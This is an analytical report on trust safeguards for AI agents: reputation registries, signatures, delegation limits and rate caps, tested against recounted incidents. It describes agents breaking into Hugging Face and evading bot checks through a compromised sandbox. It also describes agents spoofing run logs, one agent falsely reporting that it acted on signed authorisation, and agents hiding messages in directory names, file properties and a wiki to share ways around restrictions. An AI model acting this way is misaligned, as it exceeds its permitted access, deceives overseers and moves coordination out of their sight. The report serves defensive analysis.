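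Among agents that still had some ratings after flagged reviewers were removed, the flagged ratings had raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain, so not all of them were self-promotion. Automated reviewers that give every agent a middling score could have caused the drop on BNB Smart Chain without anyone intending harm.

Cheap reviews weaken reputation as a deterrent, because an agent that loses its good name loses no more than it would cost to replace it. One perfect rating lifts the median agent's average above 90 and costs about a quarter of a cent on Base. Among agents whose payments Xiong and colleagues could trace there, the median had received $0.70, roughly 260 times as much. If an agent can restore its standing this cheaply, the threat of bad ratings adds almost nothing to the deterrent effect of a deposit.

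Later data support the same conclusion. *Web3 x AI Agents* finds that 505,567 ratings came from only 21,872 addresses, and that one address wrote every rating on the Gnosis blockchain. It also finds two patterns of mass registration. On BNB Smart Chain, 264,877 wallets registered an average of 1.2 agents each, while on Avalanche 54 wallets registered an average of 33.5. Limiting the number of agents per wallet would do nothing to stop the first pattern, and checking that every owner is a real person would do little to stop the second unless the number of agents per person were also capped.

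*Tempting the Agent* (2026) attributes the underlying problem to a gap between protocol identity and economic identity, and concludes that ERC-8004 provides only the first. A registry can confirm that two entries are different without revealing that they have the same owner. Moltbook, the social network for agents, had a similar problem. Reid and colleagues report that security researchers could find only about 17,000 people behind its more than 1.5 million agents, or one person for every 88 agents. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each person at most one basic credential and visibly tying every agent to its owner.

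The registry's defenders have two good answers. At least one service, Helixa, already computes its own scores instead of using the raw average, as the designers intended. The public record may also miss a lot of trust between agents. A commenter on *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, points out that agents may judge one another elsewhere and record only some of the results. These answers leave open the possibility that a better system will be built on the registry, but they don't give a stranger a reason to rely on its current ratings.

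### Nineteen keys on a message board

The OpenAI agents faced the same problem of trusting strangers, and some solved part of it within hours. At about 07:00 UTC on 13 July, according to Wijk and colleagues, an agent on the message board admitted accidentally posting under another agent's name and setting off an unwanted action. Another agent worried that somebody might do this deliberately, since anyone could post under any name. An agent then announced that future go-aheads would need a signature.

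An agent posted a public key next to the name it had chosen and signed its later messages. As with a signed A2A card, the signatures linked the messages to whoever held the key but did not show who that was.

By around 08:00, an agent had checked several signatures, announced that the first was valid and authorised a step in the group's work. Another created a key to use only for high-stakes messages. But one agent ran a script because the message about it looked signed. It did not check the signature, and then reported that it had acted "per SIGNED" authorisation.

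At least 19 agents had posted keys by the end of 13 July, and they had sent 429 signed messages. That is less than 1% of the roughly 63,000 readable messages from the whole period, though the signing scheme began only on the last day of that period. It came too late to help with the break-in, which had peaked two days earlier. The scheme outlasted the agents that started it, because later agents rediscovered the board and sent many more signed messages.

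### A valid signature on an unauthorised plan

The signatures showed who had sent a message. In computer security this is called *authentication*, as distinct from *authorisation*, which concerns whether the sender may do what the message proposes. If Ana's agent signs a request to use Ben's quota, the cluster can verify that the request came from Ana's agent, but not whether Ben agreed to it.

An AP2 mandate also covers authorisation, because it states what the agent may do and carries the user's signature. A similar check on the message board would have required every go-ahead to trace back to OpenAI. No go-ahead could have passed, because OpenAI had not approved the project. The agents instead accepted permission from one another, and the signatures made that permission look more official.

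In *The Crowd in the Machine*, Simon (2026) distinguishes more broadly between coordinating well, holding accurate beliefs and staying within permitted bounds. A group that succeeds at one may fail at the others. The OpenAI agents improved their means of coordination while they were wrong about how the test would be scored and were pursuing a project outside their instructions. Simon, who works at Microsoft Security and has studied how people communicate in disasters, relied on published accounts of the incident, which do not establish whether the signatures improved the agents' coordination.

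Signatures could not have corrected the mistake about the scorer either. The agents had read a paper about the test and then confirmed its contents to one another. Repeating the belief in signed messages would have added no evidence beyond the paper's. Simon adds that stronger authentication might even help a false belief spread, because agents would know it came from a source they trusted.

Authentication therefore helps agents rely on one another whether or not anyone has authorised their project. A marketplace that gives every agent a verified key makes honest trade easier, but it also gives a swarm a means of authentication that the OpenAI agents had to improvise. This is a weak reason to withhold keys, since those agents needed only about an hour to manage without an official scheme. It is a much better reason to tie official keys to owners, because an official key could then be traced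 to a company that can switch the agent off, while the agents' own keys could be traced only to names they had made up.

### Six safeguards against three cases

Nobody has tested these safeguards against the break-in at Hugging Face, the fight between three Claude agents over one codebase, or the price fixing by agents in Anthropic's market game. The conclusions below are therefore inferences from how each safeguard works and what the agents did, and they assume the safeguard was in place and working.

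| Safeguard | Hugging Face break-in | Fight over the codebase | Price collusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | Partly. It could have sped up tracing, but a stolen login carries its owner's name. | Partly. The agents would have known about one another, but their instructions would still have conflicted. | No. The sellers did not need to hide who they were. |
| **Delegation limits** | Partly. They could have made the leaked logins useless, but not repaired the flaw in the servers. | Yes, for much of the sabotage, if no agent could disable another's account or programs. | No. Each seller was entitled to set its own price. |
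| **Reputation** | No. Hugging Face never chose to deal with these agents. | No. The agents had no earlier dealings to rate. | No. It might help sellers find reliable partners. |
| **Deposits** | Hardly. Any money at risk would have been OpenAI's. | No. One company ran all three agents. | Only if somebody could prove an agreement. |
| **Proof of execution** | No. It could have exposed false logs, but would also have certified the attack. | No. It could have identified the program that did the damage. | No. Every price would have been a genuine result. |
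| **Institutional rules** | Yes, if OpenAI had enforced them on its own systems. | Yes. Somebody could have decided which language to use. | Partly. Fines can work if an operator sees every firm's output. |

The Hugging Face case gives some direct evidence on identity and credential checks. Hugging Face rejected some of the agents as bots because their requests came from an OpenAI server, and the agents looked for ways around this. They later ran the attack from another company's cloud sandbox, which they had already broken into. A crude check on where requests came from hindered the agents, but they could get past it by using someone else's computer.

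One agent found logins exposed on the internet. They would have been useless to it if they had worked only with a particular key, as AP2 mandates do. This restriction might only have delayed the agents, because they were also trying to open their own accounts. Once the agents could make the servers run their commands, no permission check kept them from the data those servers could reach.

Expiry and revocation stopped individual agents in two cases. One agent considered using a private login to a software site, but noticed that it had expired, found that it could not create a new one and decided to wait. Another found that its Hugging Face login no longer worked and told the board that this attack was no longer possible. Two cases are limited evidence, and in the second Hugging Face had already discovered the intrusion, but they still support the argument for short-lived credentials.

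Proof of execution would also have addressed the agents' tampering with logs. Some had learned to make the log of a run record one command while the machine carried out another. In one test, the log contained a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output was "SPOOFTEST". Wijk and colleagues found clear evidence of such tampering in at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records. Secure hardware that signed each command from outside the agent's reach would have made this harder and produced an accurate record of an attack, but someone would still have had to read that record.

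Whether delegation limits would have stopped the fight over the codebase depends on how the owner divides up the permissions. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Find AI Agents Creating Malware to Attack Each Other* (2026) attributes the fight to conflicting instructions and a lack of strict controls. An owner could stop each agent from killing the others' programs. But all three agents had been told to rewrite the same Python program, so each needed permission to change it and could still have overwritten the others' work.

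Price collusion is the hardest case because each action looks legitimate on its own. Some safeguards could help a cartel. Its members have to know who undercut them before they can punish the offender, and signed price lists would provide proof. They could then use ratings to warn other sellers against the offender. Buyers could use the same records to expose an agreement, but there may be no agreement to find if agents only watch a public board and match one another's prices.

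In the three clearest successes in the table, one company ran every agent and could have imposed the limits without a shared protocol. Nobody has that power in an open environment, where agents have different owners, so the safeguards that would have worked best in these incidents are hardest to provide there.

### Directory names and a forgotten wiki

An A2A safeguard would have had nothing to check in the OpenAI agents' message board or file exchanges, because none of this was A2A traffic. Agents wrote their messages as directory names on a server that supplied software packages. They also hid text in the properties of stored files and requested nonexistent discussion pages so that the server would store the made-up page names. Some exchanged files through an outside service or through datasets on Hugging Face itself.

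Simon compares this incident with an earlier one in which agents had even less suitable tools. From May 2026, OpenAI agents doing timed web research had read-only access to the internet, but they found an old feature that let them write to a dormant German-language programming wiki. They made about 17,000 edits under more than 3,700 names, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. When a moderator began deleting pages in alphabetical order, agents made backup copies whose names began with "ZZZ".

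Almost anything that one agent can change and another can read may serve as a communication channel, as a public list of prices did in Anthropic's market game. Banning private messages between agents would therefore not reliably prevent coordination. A more demanding protocol might also push some agents towards unofficial channels.

An owner can still limit what its agents reach. Reid and colleagues advise companies to make their agents refuse to interact outside infrastructure the companies trust, and to set hard limits on how many actions an agent can take and how much it can consume. Such limits could have hampered the OpenAI agents even if nobody had recognised the message board. Each agent sent an average of about 53 readable messages in five days, but a typical shared file took up nearly 190 separate entries. A cap of 50 entries an hour would hardly have slowed ordinary conversation,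 but sending a typical file would have taken almost four hours. The agents might have got around the cap by splitting files among several senders.

These limits work only if software enforces them and the agent can't alter that software, since an agent may disobey an instruction to stay on approved channels. They also don't restrict other owners' agents.

### Tools for trade between strangers

Defenders can fairly object that these protocols are meant for trade between strangers, not for containing hostile agents. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* argues that the purpose of such infrastructure is to let people safely delegate more kinds of action. Agents should act within mandates and leave evidence, so that others can later establish who authorised a payment, what limits applied and whether the service was delivered.

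By that standard, the safeguards do better. A narrow mandate still limits what a hijacked shopping agent can spend, and some payment systems have a party that can require identification. Reid and colleagues report that Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets the merchant and both banks recognise that an agent made a purchase. A card network can refuse a payment that lacks this information. The empty entries in ERC-8004 are therefore a poor guide to how well identification works in networks that control who may join.

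Traceability could also have helped in July. If each request had carried a verified link to OpenAI, Hugging Face would have known whom to call roughly a week before OpenAI discovered that its own agents had taken part in the attack.

But this benefit depends on agents using their own identities. Hugging Face would have traced a request made with a leaked login to the login's owner, whose only mistake was exposing it. In an open registry, the trail may end at a wallet created for a single use.

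*Web3 x AI Agents* proposes making it harder to create identities and post reviews, for example by requiring a deposit for each registration or proof that each reviewer is a real person. But even a one-dollar deposit would exceed the $0.70 that the median agent on Base had received.
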